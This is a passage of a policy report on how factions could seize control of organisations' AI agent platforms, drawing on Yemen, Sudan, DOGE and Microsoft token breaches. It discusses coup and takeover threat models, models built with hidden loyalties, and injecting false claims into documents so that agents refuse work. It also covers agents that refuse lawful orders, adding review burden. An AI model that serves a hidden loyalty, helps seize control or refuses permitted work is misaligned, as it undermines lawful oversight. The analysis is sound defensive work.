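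Citizen Lab (2015), a Canadian research group, found that YemenNet was using products from the Canadian company Netsweeper to block political content, independent news sites and all Israeli web addresses. The Washington Times (2018), citing research by Recorded Future, reported that the Houthis also altered government websites and made money from cryptocurrencies.

Yemen's recognised government lacked a working internet provider outside the rebels' control. Small Wars Journal recounts that it eventually set up AdenNet, in Aden, with money from the United Arab Emirates and Chinese equipment. Until then, YemenNet had been the country's only internet provider, according to the digital-rights group SMEX. Alhurra's *Starlink and Yemen’s Digital Sovereignty* dates AdenNet to 2022, but it must be older, because Recorded Future's 2018 research already covered it.

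AdenNet had only limited success, which Alhurra attributes to several factors, including the concentration of the country's servers in Sana'a, the difficulty of building a rival network and allegations of corruption. The government's information minister, who had a reason to stress his enemy's income, told Alhurra that the Houthis made roughly $500 million a year by controlling telecommunications, and that $240 million of this came from internet and data services.

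The New Arab put the revenue of a single company, Yemen Mobile, at more than 300 billion rials a year. That is about $560 million at the exchange rate it used, so the two figures probably measure different things. It also reported that the Houthis added a war tax to telephone and internet bills. People in government-held areas paid it too, so they helped fund the government's opponents.

Of the three results, this case counts as rule. The Houthis kept YemenNet for years, it went on serving customers across the front line, and a foreign-backed rival failed to displace it. But the Houthis had taken the capital by force before they ran the network. YemenNet gave an armed government money and control over information, and there is little sign that it could have made the Houthis a government without their army.

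### Sudan's data centres in 2024

In Sudan, a faction gained much less from holding the machines. War broke out in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. By early 2024 the RSF held the main Khartoum data centres of all three large telephone companies, Zain, Sudani and MTN, according to Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan*.

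That February most of the country lost its telephone and internet service. *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* (Reuters, 2024) cites four people in the industry who said the RSF began shutting down the networks on 5 February and finished two days later. Internet measurements cited by Global Voices show that the MTN and Sudani networks had already failed on 2 February.

Sudan Tribune's *Sudan experiences widespread internet outage amidst war and accusation* reported that an RSF official denied responsibility and blamed the army. The industry sources, the telecommunications regulator and Zain all blamed the RSF, which accused the regulator of siding with the army. Both sides faced accusations of cutting off areas held by the other.

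The blackout left almost 30 million people without telephone or internet service for several weeks, according to Clingendael's *Internet Lifeline Sudan*. It also stopped many payments, because trade had come to depend on electronic wallets. The RSF apparently wanted to restore service in Darfur, a western region it controlled. RSF soldiers had threatened a blackout unless engineers repaired the network there, according to *Sudan left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout*, a version of the Reuters report in Shepparton News. A telecommunications official blamed the fault in Darfur on a lack of fuel and dangerous working conditions.

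The missing safeguard was a spare data centre outside Khartoum. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan’s internet partially restored* (2024) reports that Sudani set up a temporary one in Port Sudan, and that most cities could use Sudani's services again by 12 February. Zain and MTN had not yet restored full service. Khartoum and large parts of the country stayed cut off for longer.

The RSF could disrupt the networks but could not run them as it wanted. According to Zain's account in Sudan Tribune, the company's technicians were restoring service to two cities in Darfur while the RSF kept shutting down the generators that powered the wider network. The RSF still needed those technicians. AI agents might one day do some of their work, such as changing a network's settings, but they would not have solved the fuel shortage.

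Sudani could route around the RSF within days, whereas Yemen's government struggled for years to build an alternative to YemenNet. A defender can judge which case an organisation resembles by estimating how long it would take to resume its most important work elsewhere. For an AI management platform, that time depends on whether someone outside the platform has copies of the agents' instructions, settings and data, and a contract for computers to run the agents on.

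An AI management platform might give a faction more power than either case shows. YemenNet and Sudan's data centres mainly carried other people's messages, but agents can also decide who receives a permit, a pension or a tax inspection. A faction that controlled them could reward supporters and punish opponents every day.

### The disputed US case of 2025

In January 2025, US President Trump issued an executive order creating the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led. The order required agencies to give DOGE full and prompt access to their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. The people who gained access held government posts, and the dispute was over whether their access was lawful.

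The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the government's staff records, gave administrator-level permissions to about 20 DOGE staff who had not completed the required privacy training, according to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026). The systems covered tens of millions of past and present employees and job applicants.

DOGE staff also gained access at the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service. The bureau handles nearly 90% of federal payments, according to a letter from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). According to *"DOGE" Access to Treasury Payment Systems Raises Serious Risks*, by the think tank CBPP, senior civil servants resisted DOGE's requests for access, and Musk spoke publicly of stopping certain payments. The senators cited press reports that the Treasury had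 pushed out its top career official after he resisted.

GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found that one of two DOGE employees it examined at the Treasury could view, copy and print data in three payment systems. For about a day, the bureau also mistakenly let him change data in one of them, including payment amounts. GAO found no sign that he had changed anything, and the bureau did not believe he knew he could. The bureau removed his access on 6 February 2025, the day he resigned and less than a week after he received most of it. The senators' letter says he had access for over a year, which GAO's dates contradict.

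The other employee had no login to the payment systems, but he could ask the bureau's staff to open any of them and show him what he wanted. The logs recorded only the staff's accounts, so the bureau could not list what he had seen. A map of logins and permissions would not have shown his access, although he could in effect see everything that the people who worked for him could see.

The mistake over changing data happened because nobody checked the permissions granted against those approved. GAO found that the bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 safeguards it examined. The first employee also sent unencrypted payment information to another agency without approval.

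In its *Brief for Defendants-Appellants* (2025), filed by the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, the government argues that the Treasury lawfully hired the two men to modernise its payment systems and help reduce fraud. The bureau gave one of them a monitored laptop and a separate copy of some of the software to work on. The government argues that hiring staff and giving them access is routine internal management, which courts cannot review, and that the 19 states that sued had suffered no concrete harm.

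In their *Brief for State Appellees* (2026), the states reply that the decision to grant access itself harmed them. The federal workers and unions who sued OPM argued that it had broken the Privacy Act, which limits how agencies share personal records with each other.

The government has won most of the rulings on appeal and on the Treasury's systems:

- In August 2025 an appeals court ruled for it on access at OPM, the Treasury and the Department of Education. Government Executive (2025) quotes the majority's view that DOGE staff had a broad task and were not snooping on particular people. The court refused to rehear the case in spring 2026, according to Mealey's' *Mandate Issued In Unions’ DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026).
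- In March 2026 a Washington judge rejected a challenge by unions over Treasury data because they had not shown a final agency decision that she could review (Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026)).
- In April 2026 the full appeals court lifted limits on DOGE's access to Social Security data, as Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026) reported. The challengers had not shown that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without early relief.
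- In September 2026 a New York judge dismissed the states' case over the Treasury. IBTimes UK's *Letitia James's DOGE Treasury Case Thrown Out by Judge* (2026) explains that the Treasury's DOGE team had dissolved and its members had left. The states had also failed to allege that they had finally lost any federal funding, according to Law360's *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit*.

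The challengers won their clearest victory on 20 October 2026, when Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had acted unlawfully. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (2026), by Trujillo, who represents the challengers, reports that Cote found violations of two parts of the Privacy Act, one on sharing records and one on keeping them secure. Cote also found no evidence that a plan to modernise OPM had prompted such broad access.

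OPM had argued that the case no longer mattered because it had new procedures and its few remaining DOGE staff had lost their access. Cote had already answered that the government could drop those procedures once the case ended, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. She had not decided on a remedy when FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) appeared. The challengers want her to order any extracted data deleted. Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid* reports that a proposed class action over employees' data is also continuing in Washington.

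The DOGE case is weak evidence about what a rival faction could do, because its staff had the president's support and agency leaders arranged their access. It is better evidence about how fast courts act. A judge temporarily restricted access to the Treasury's systems one day after the states sued and eight days after the main access began. The ruling against OPM came about 20 months after the challengers sued, after many of the DOGE staff had left. A court can shorten a takeover if somebody notices and sues at once, but a faction that needs control for only a week may finish before any judge hears about it.

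### Companies, boards and administrators

A company's shareholders usually elect its board, and the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive. If the administrators stay loyal to a dismissed chief executive, the board needs outside help to enforce its decision.

| Legal right of the board | What hostile administrators could still do | Who could help the board |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | Keep her login working | The platform's supplier, if it can reset the accounts |
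| Choose who may authorise payments | Have agents send payments in the old signatories' names | The bank, once it accepts the board's new list |
| End a supplier's contract | Move the agents and their data elsewhere | A court, and the new supplier if it obeys the court |
| See the company's finances | Have agents produce false reports | Auditors who get their figures directly from the bank |

Suppose the company's agents pay suppliers $3 million a day and the bank needs two days to confirm the board's new list. The faction could misdirect up to $6 million before the bank stopped it. The faction could also copy trade secrets, and if a competitor learned them, no court order could reverse that. But it would struggle to run the company for long, because banks, major customers and courts would normally side with the board once they knew the facts.

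A company may be harder to rule through a captured platform than a state, because courts and banks outside the company can enforce the board's decisions. A faction that takes over a state may also control its courts, police and central bank, and then no higher authority in the country can remove it.

The board's legal advantage helps little if the board doesn't know anything is wrong. A chief executive and two loyal administrators could use the agents for their own purposes for years while the board received reassuring reports from those same agents. A worried employee might once have warned a director, but as agents replace staff, fewer people are in a position to do so. The board should therefore have some employees who can read the platform's logs and report to directors without going through the chief executive.

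The most power is at stake at a company that develops AI. Forethought points out that the chief executive of such a company could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of its best models, and that employees would find this hard to prevent. If the chief executive used them to put hidden loyalties into models that ministries and armies later bought, a failure of control inside one company could give one person power over a state.

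## Decide how far to centralise command and who has the final say

The more agents an organisation runs from one platform, the more power a faction gains by capturing it. Splitting the agents among several platforms reduces what a faction can gain from any one of them, but gives it more platforms to attack. The organisation also has to decide who has the final say, because the platform's supplier can override the organisation's administrators, and two groups may each claim to be the supplier's customer.

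### One platform or several

An organisation that manages all its agents on one platform has a full list of them, applies the same rules to them all and can stop them quickly. Its security staff have only one system to learn and watch, but an attacker can reach every agent by breaking into that system. If the organisation uses several platforms, a break-in at one leaves the others under its control. However, each platform has its own administrators, updates and faults, and a small security team may neglect one of the platforms.

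Suppose the ministry divides its 1,000 agents equally among its platforms, and each platform has a 5% chance of falling to attackers in a year. If the platforms fall independently, the chances are as follows.

| Platforms | Lose at least some agents | Lose at least half | Lose all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 1.4% | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.006% | Almost zero |

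The average loss is 50 agents a year in every row. With one platform, it is 5% of 1,000, and with four, it is four times 5% of 250. Splitting the agents replaces a rare loss of all 1,000 with smaller, more frequent losses. This is worthwhile if losing all 1,000 agents would do more than four times as much harm as losing 250, which is likely if the ministry could keep working with the other 750.

The right number of platforms depends on how many agents a faction needs. If 500 would be enough, two platforms are worse than one, because the faction can succeed by capturing either. Spreading the 50 agents that pay grants over four platforms would raise the chance of losing some of them from 5% to 18.5%, so the ministry should keep them together on the platform with the strictest rules.

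The 5% risk may also change when the ministry adds platforms. If the same security team had to defend four platforms and the risk to each rose to 8%, the average loss would rise to 80 agents. The chance of losing some agents would be 28%, but the chance of losing all of them would still be only 0.004%.

These low chances of total loss hold only if the platforms are independent. Suppose all four use one identity system, which has a 2% chance of being hijacked. Whoever hijacks it can reset the administrators' logins on every platform, so the chance of losing all 1,000 agents is at least 2%, more than 3,000 times the figure in the table. Total loss is still less likely with four platforms than with one, which would also depend on the identity system and have a 6.9% chance of being hijacked. Going from four platforms to ten would hardly reduce the chance of total loss, but giving each platform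 its own identity system would remove this shared risk.

Links between platforms can undo the separation in the same way. If the ministry connects its four platforms to one console that can command the agents on all of them, an attacker needs to take over only that console.

The ministry can keep much of the benefit of centralisation without central command. Each platform can send details of its agents to a shared inventory that has no power to change them. A central team can write the rules, which each platform's administrators install after their own second approval. An emergency stop can cover all the platforms if its holders can halt agents but not direct them. Changes will be slower under this arrangement because an urgent repair needs four approvals instead of one, and a platform that falls behind on updates will have weaker rules. Anyone who stole a copy of the inventory could also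 use it to identify which agents were worth hijacking.

### The supplier stands above the administrators

A customer's administrators control a rented platform only within a system the supplier runs. The supplier's staff write the software that checks logins, and the supplier holds the signing keys that make login tokens valid. Someone who steals one of these keys can make valid tokens and bypass the customer's login checks, however strong they are.

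In 2023, a hacking group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to make its own login tokens, according to the official US account, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including those of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

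Several safeguards were missing. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed doing so. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open organisations' mailboxes too, so the group could have read essentially any account on Microsoft's email service. Microsoft also failed to notice the theft. The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June, and the next day its custom alerts pointed to the same problem. Those alerts used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft took ten days after the department's warning to find that the group was making its own tokens.

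The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It recommended that cloud companies include adequate logs at no extra charge. Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key when the board finished its review in March 2024. The review describes spies reading mail rather than commanding systems, but the case is still strong evidence that a failure at a supplier can defeat precautions at many customers at once.

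*One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes a flaw that Mollema found in July 2025 in Entra ID, the identity system behind Microsoft's Agent 365. The flaw would have let him pose as any user, including a Global Administrator, at almost any organisation that used Entra ID. He could then have created new administrators and given them any permission. No setting available to customers would have stopped him. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

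Mollema tested the flaw only on his own systems and reported it on 14 July. Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later and found no sign that anyone had abused it. The 2025 flaw therefore shows how far an attack could have gone, whereas the key stolen in 2023 was part of a real attack. Customers could do little to check Microsoft's finding, because an intruder could have read their directory of users and settings without leaving a record. Changes to the directory usually left a record, but they would have seemed to come from a genuine administrator to anyone who didn't know what to look for.

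Microsoft told customers in its notice that they didn't need to do anything. SecurityWeek objected that this disguised how serious the danger had been. According to Practical 365's *Death by Token*, the flaw had gone undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's company-wide security programme.

Agent 365 was not yet on sale in July 2025. If a similar flaw appeared today, an attacker might be able to take command of agents at thousands of organisations. A ministry with four separate platforms would lose control of all four if their administrators signed in through Entra ID.

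Mollema thinks the separate clouds Microsoft runs for some governments were probably safe from an attack launched from the public cloud, because they use their own signing keys. He couldn't test this because he had no access to those clouds. If he is right, the separate keys protected customers better than anything they could have configured themselves.

A customer should therefore ask its supplier which keys can sign tokens for its platform, and which other customers depend on the same keys. The contract should give the customer the logs needed to detect misuse, and should require two of the customer's administrators to approve any access by the supplier's staff. The approval rule restrains staff who use the normal support route, but not someone who controls the supplier's login software. Only systems the supplier doesn't run, such as a payment system with its own limits, can protect against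 that.

### Buy from several independent suppliers

To make coups harder, Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Governments need both measures, because one commander could still control AI from several suppliers.

The ministry may depend on a single company even if it buys its platforms from different ones. Two platforms may run the same model, rent computers from the same cloud company and check logins through the same identity system. To find out, the ministry can list every company that could change or stop each platform. If one company is on all the lists, the ministry depends on it.

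Using more suppliers also gives outsiders more possible ways in, since each supplier has its own support staff, software updates and faults. A small agency may be unable to supervise two suppliers properly. It might get more protection from one well-run platform and a second supplier with a narrow task, such as checking payments before they are sent. The second supplier could block a false payment but not order one.

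Using several suppliers also makes it easier to switch between them. If one goes bankrupt, is compromised by attackers or sides with a faction, the ministry already has staff who know another platform. Switching works only if those staff have practised moving the agents, because each supplier may store instructions and permissions in a different form.

### Separate command, audit and the power to stop

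A ministry that uses several suppliers can still leave too much power with one office. It can divide that power so that the people who command the agents cannot hide what they do or prevent others from stopping them. A tax authority might divide it like this.

| Power | Possible holder | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The authority's director and administrators | Change instructions and permissions | Delete logs or disable the stop |
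| Audit | The national audit office | Read every setting and log, and report to parliament | Change anything |
| Stop | A security office in another ministry | Halt agents | Command or restart them |

If the command and audit offices each had an independent 5% chance of falling to a faction, the chance of both falling would be 0.25%. A faction that took command would therefore usually still have honest auditors watching it. But auditors who could read everything would become a target for spies, so they should see taxpayers' details only when an investigation requires it.

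The separation fails if one person can dismiss all the holders. A head of government who can replace the director, the chief auditor and the head of security in an afternoon has all three powers in practice, so different bodies should appoint them. The authority could also make each new holder wait 30 days for a login while a deputy fills in. That would give parliament and the courts time to object, but it would also delay replacing someone incompetent.

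Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It argues that they still help, partly because a leader acting alone could not remove some of them, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. This argument is strongest where another institution controls the safeguard, and weaker where the leader's own party runs that institution.

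### Agree whom the supplier obeys in a dispute

After a board dismisses a chief executive, each may ask the platform's supplier to reset the administrators' logins and lock the other out. Without an agreed rule on whose instructions to follow, the supplier's support staff would in effect decide who runs the company. The company should settle that rule in its contract with the supplier before any dispute, when nobody knows which side the rule will favour.

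The contract first has to state who can declare a dispute. A faction could paralyse the lawful leadership with one phone call if any employee had this right, but the rule would offer no protection against the chief executive if only she had it. A company might give the right to any two directors or to its outside auditor. A ministry might give it to the highest court and to the chair of parliament's audit committee.

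Once somebody declares a dispute, the supplier could restore the platform's settings from the day before and freeze them. The agents would continue routine work, such as paying pensions at the existing rates. Neither side could appoint administrators, raise payment limits, delete records or export data. For a company, the contract could name an arbitrator who must give a temporary ruling within 72 hours. A ministry would probably have to wait for a court.

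In a disputed election, a freeze favours the incumbent, because the agents continue to follow the incumbent's instructions. A long freeze would also cause practical problems, for example when a new law changes pension rates. The contract could let a caretaker, such as the ministry's most senior career official, make changes that a court or both sides have approved. Both sides would then try to influence the caretaker, so the contract should name the post in advance and limit what its holder can change.

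The supplier also needs to know what counts as proof. A faction could forge a court ruling or a board resolution, so the supplier's staff should confirm it by calling the court or the company's lawyers on numbers they already have. The supplier should require two senior staff to approve any transfer of control, and should notify both sides before it takes effect.

No contract can settle every case. One faction may control the court, and a foreign supplier may receive an order from its own government that conflicts with the contract. The supplier's managers would then have to choose which order to disobey. A state that cannot accept this risk could run the platform on its own computers, but the final say might then pass to whoever controlled the building that housed them, as it partly did when Sudan's paramilitaries took the data centres in Khartoum.

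### Let agents refuse plainly unlawful orders

A tax clerk can refuse to destroy the records of people who voted for the opposition, but an AI agent that replaces her may comply unless somebody designs it to refuse. Forethought therefore recommends that developers make rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. It also wants several independent groups to test whether the models follow these rules.

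Refusal is most useful against orders that would be unlawful whoever gave them. If a court has told the tax authority to keep certain records, an agent can refuse to delete them without knowing who lawfully runs the authority. An order to raise the refund limit is lawful from the director but not from a hijacker, and the agent receives the same valid credential from both. Agents that refuse unlawful orders can limit what a hijacker does, but they cannot decide which of two rivals is in charge.

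The rules have to require more than obeying the law. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company trains its AI engineers to follow every legal instruction, and its managers reject further ethical limits because these would slow the work. The AI engineers would then build hidden loyalties into the next models if no law prohibited it. In another scenario, a president has agents throughout the government put his directives first, with only minimal checks on whether those directives are legal.

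Lawyers often disagree about what is lawful. US courts were still reaching different results on DOGE's access to personnel records more than a year after the first lawsuits. An agent that refused every order of doubtful legality would obstruct ordinary government, so the rules should make agents refuse only clearly unlawful orders and send doubtful ones to a person.

Somebody then has to decide which cases are plain. If the model's developer decides, a private company can block an elected government's policies. If the head of government decides, the protection is weakest against the person who could misuse the agents most. A published list passed by the legislature would be harder for either to change alone. It might prohibit agents from deleting records under a court order, selecting people for tax inspections by their political party, or helping to stop an election. Courts could settle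 disputes about the list, but usually only after the agent had refused or obeyed.

An agent that refuses an order should report the order and the rule it would break to the auditors. It should not lock out the administrators, because a mistaken lockout would cut off the lawful leadership. A judge or another person named in the law should be able to overrule the refusal, with a permanent record of the decision.

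Mistaken refusals would take up staff time. If the authority's 3,000 agents handled 600,000 tasks a day and wrongly refused one in 10,000, lawyers would have 60 cases to review each day. At 15 minutes each, that is 15 hours of work. A faction could add to this workload by planting false claims that tasks are illegal in the documents that agents read.

Hijackers could also divide an unlawful plan into orders that each look lawful, or replace the model with one that refuses nothing. The authority therefore needs to enforce some of the same limits outside the agents. For example, a records system can block the deletion of protected files even if every agent follows an order to delete them.

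### What official guidance and commitments cover

Official guidance in 2026 focused on agents' identities and permissions. The fullest example is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), non-binding joint guidance that CISA and its foreign partners released in May.

The agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, listing it in a trusted registry and denying access to any unlisted agent. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. The people who design or operate the system, rather than the agents, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies also recommend regular outside reviews of the systems that hold the most powerful permissions.

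The agencies recommend that one central service check each agent's identity and permissions at every request, but they also recommend isolating high-risk agents and not relying on any single safeguard. An organisation can follow both recommendations by giving each group of agents its own central service. If one service checks requests for all the agents, whoever controls it can approve any request, and the agencies do not explain who should have that control.

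For risky actions, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree, and also requiring a person's approval when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents may catch a faulty or compromised agent. It gives no protection once a hijacker has taken over the platform, because the hijacker then commands all the agents that vote.

They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A government that followed this advice would leave a hijacker little to gain, but agencies are already putting agents into more important work. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended minimum permissions, logs and human approval for sensitive actions.

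The most specific official advice on administrators is still CISA's March alert after the Stryker attack, which covers device-management systems and recommends a second approval for powerful commands. The joint guidance on agents recommends logging and auditing changes to identities and privileges, but it does not call for a second approval across the platform, the identity system and the update system. An organisation could therefore follow the guidance and still leave one person able to take control of its agents alone.

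The US standards agency NIST is developing more detailed advice. In February, NIST was still asking in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) what would count as strong proof of an agent's identity, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project excludes outside agents from untrusted sources but may cover them later. NIST has since argued that each agent should have its own credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

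In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting login tokens from misuse. They advise federal agencies and cloud companies on issuing, checking and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). Microsoft failed in this area in 2023. Better token security would make a supplier harder to break into, but would not settle whom its staff should obey.

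Six AI companies made a separate voluntary agreement at the White House in September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the signatories called it "morally binding" and that it might lead to federal legislation.

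The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the government. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

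The AI labs' plan to hire auditors does not guarantee that any audit will be completed. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells such assessments and could gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair because each AI company will choose its own auditor.

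The accord also leaves out many of the companies that matter most for hijacking. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it, but Microsoft, ServiceNow and Okta, which supply the management and identity systems described earlier, did not. The published timetable covers how models behave, including whether they get into computer systems in unexpected ways. It does not require checks on who can command a company's agents, or on whether an executive could order staff to build in a hidden loyalty.

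Neither the joint guidance nor the accord's timetable covers what a supplier should do when two groups claim the same platform. A customer can write a rule for this into its contract, along with the right to send an auditor of its choice. The auditor should find out who at the supplier can sign login tokens, reset administrators' accounts or change the software, and whether anyone can do any of these things alone.
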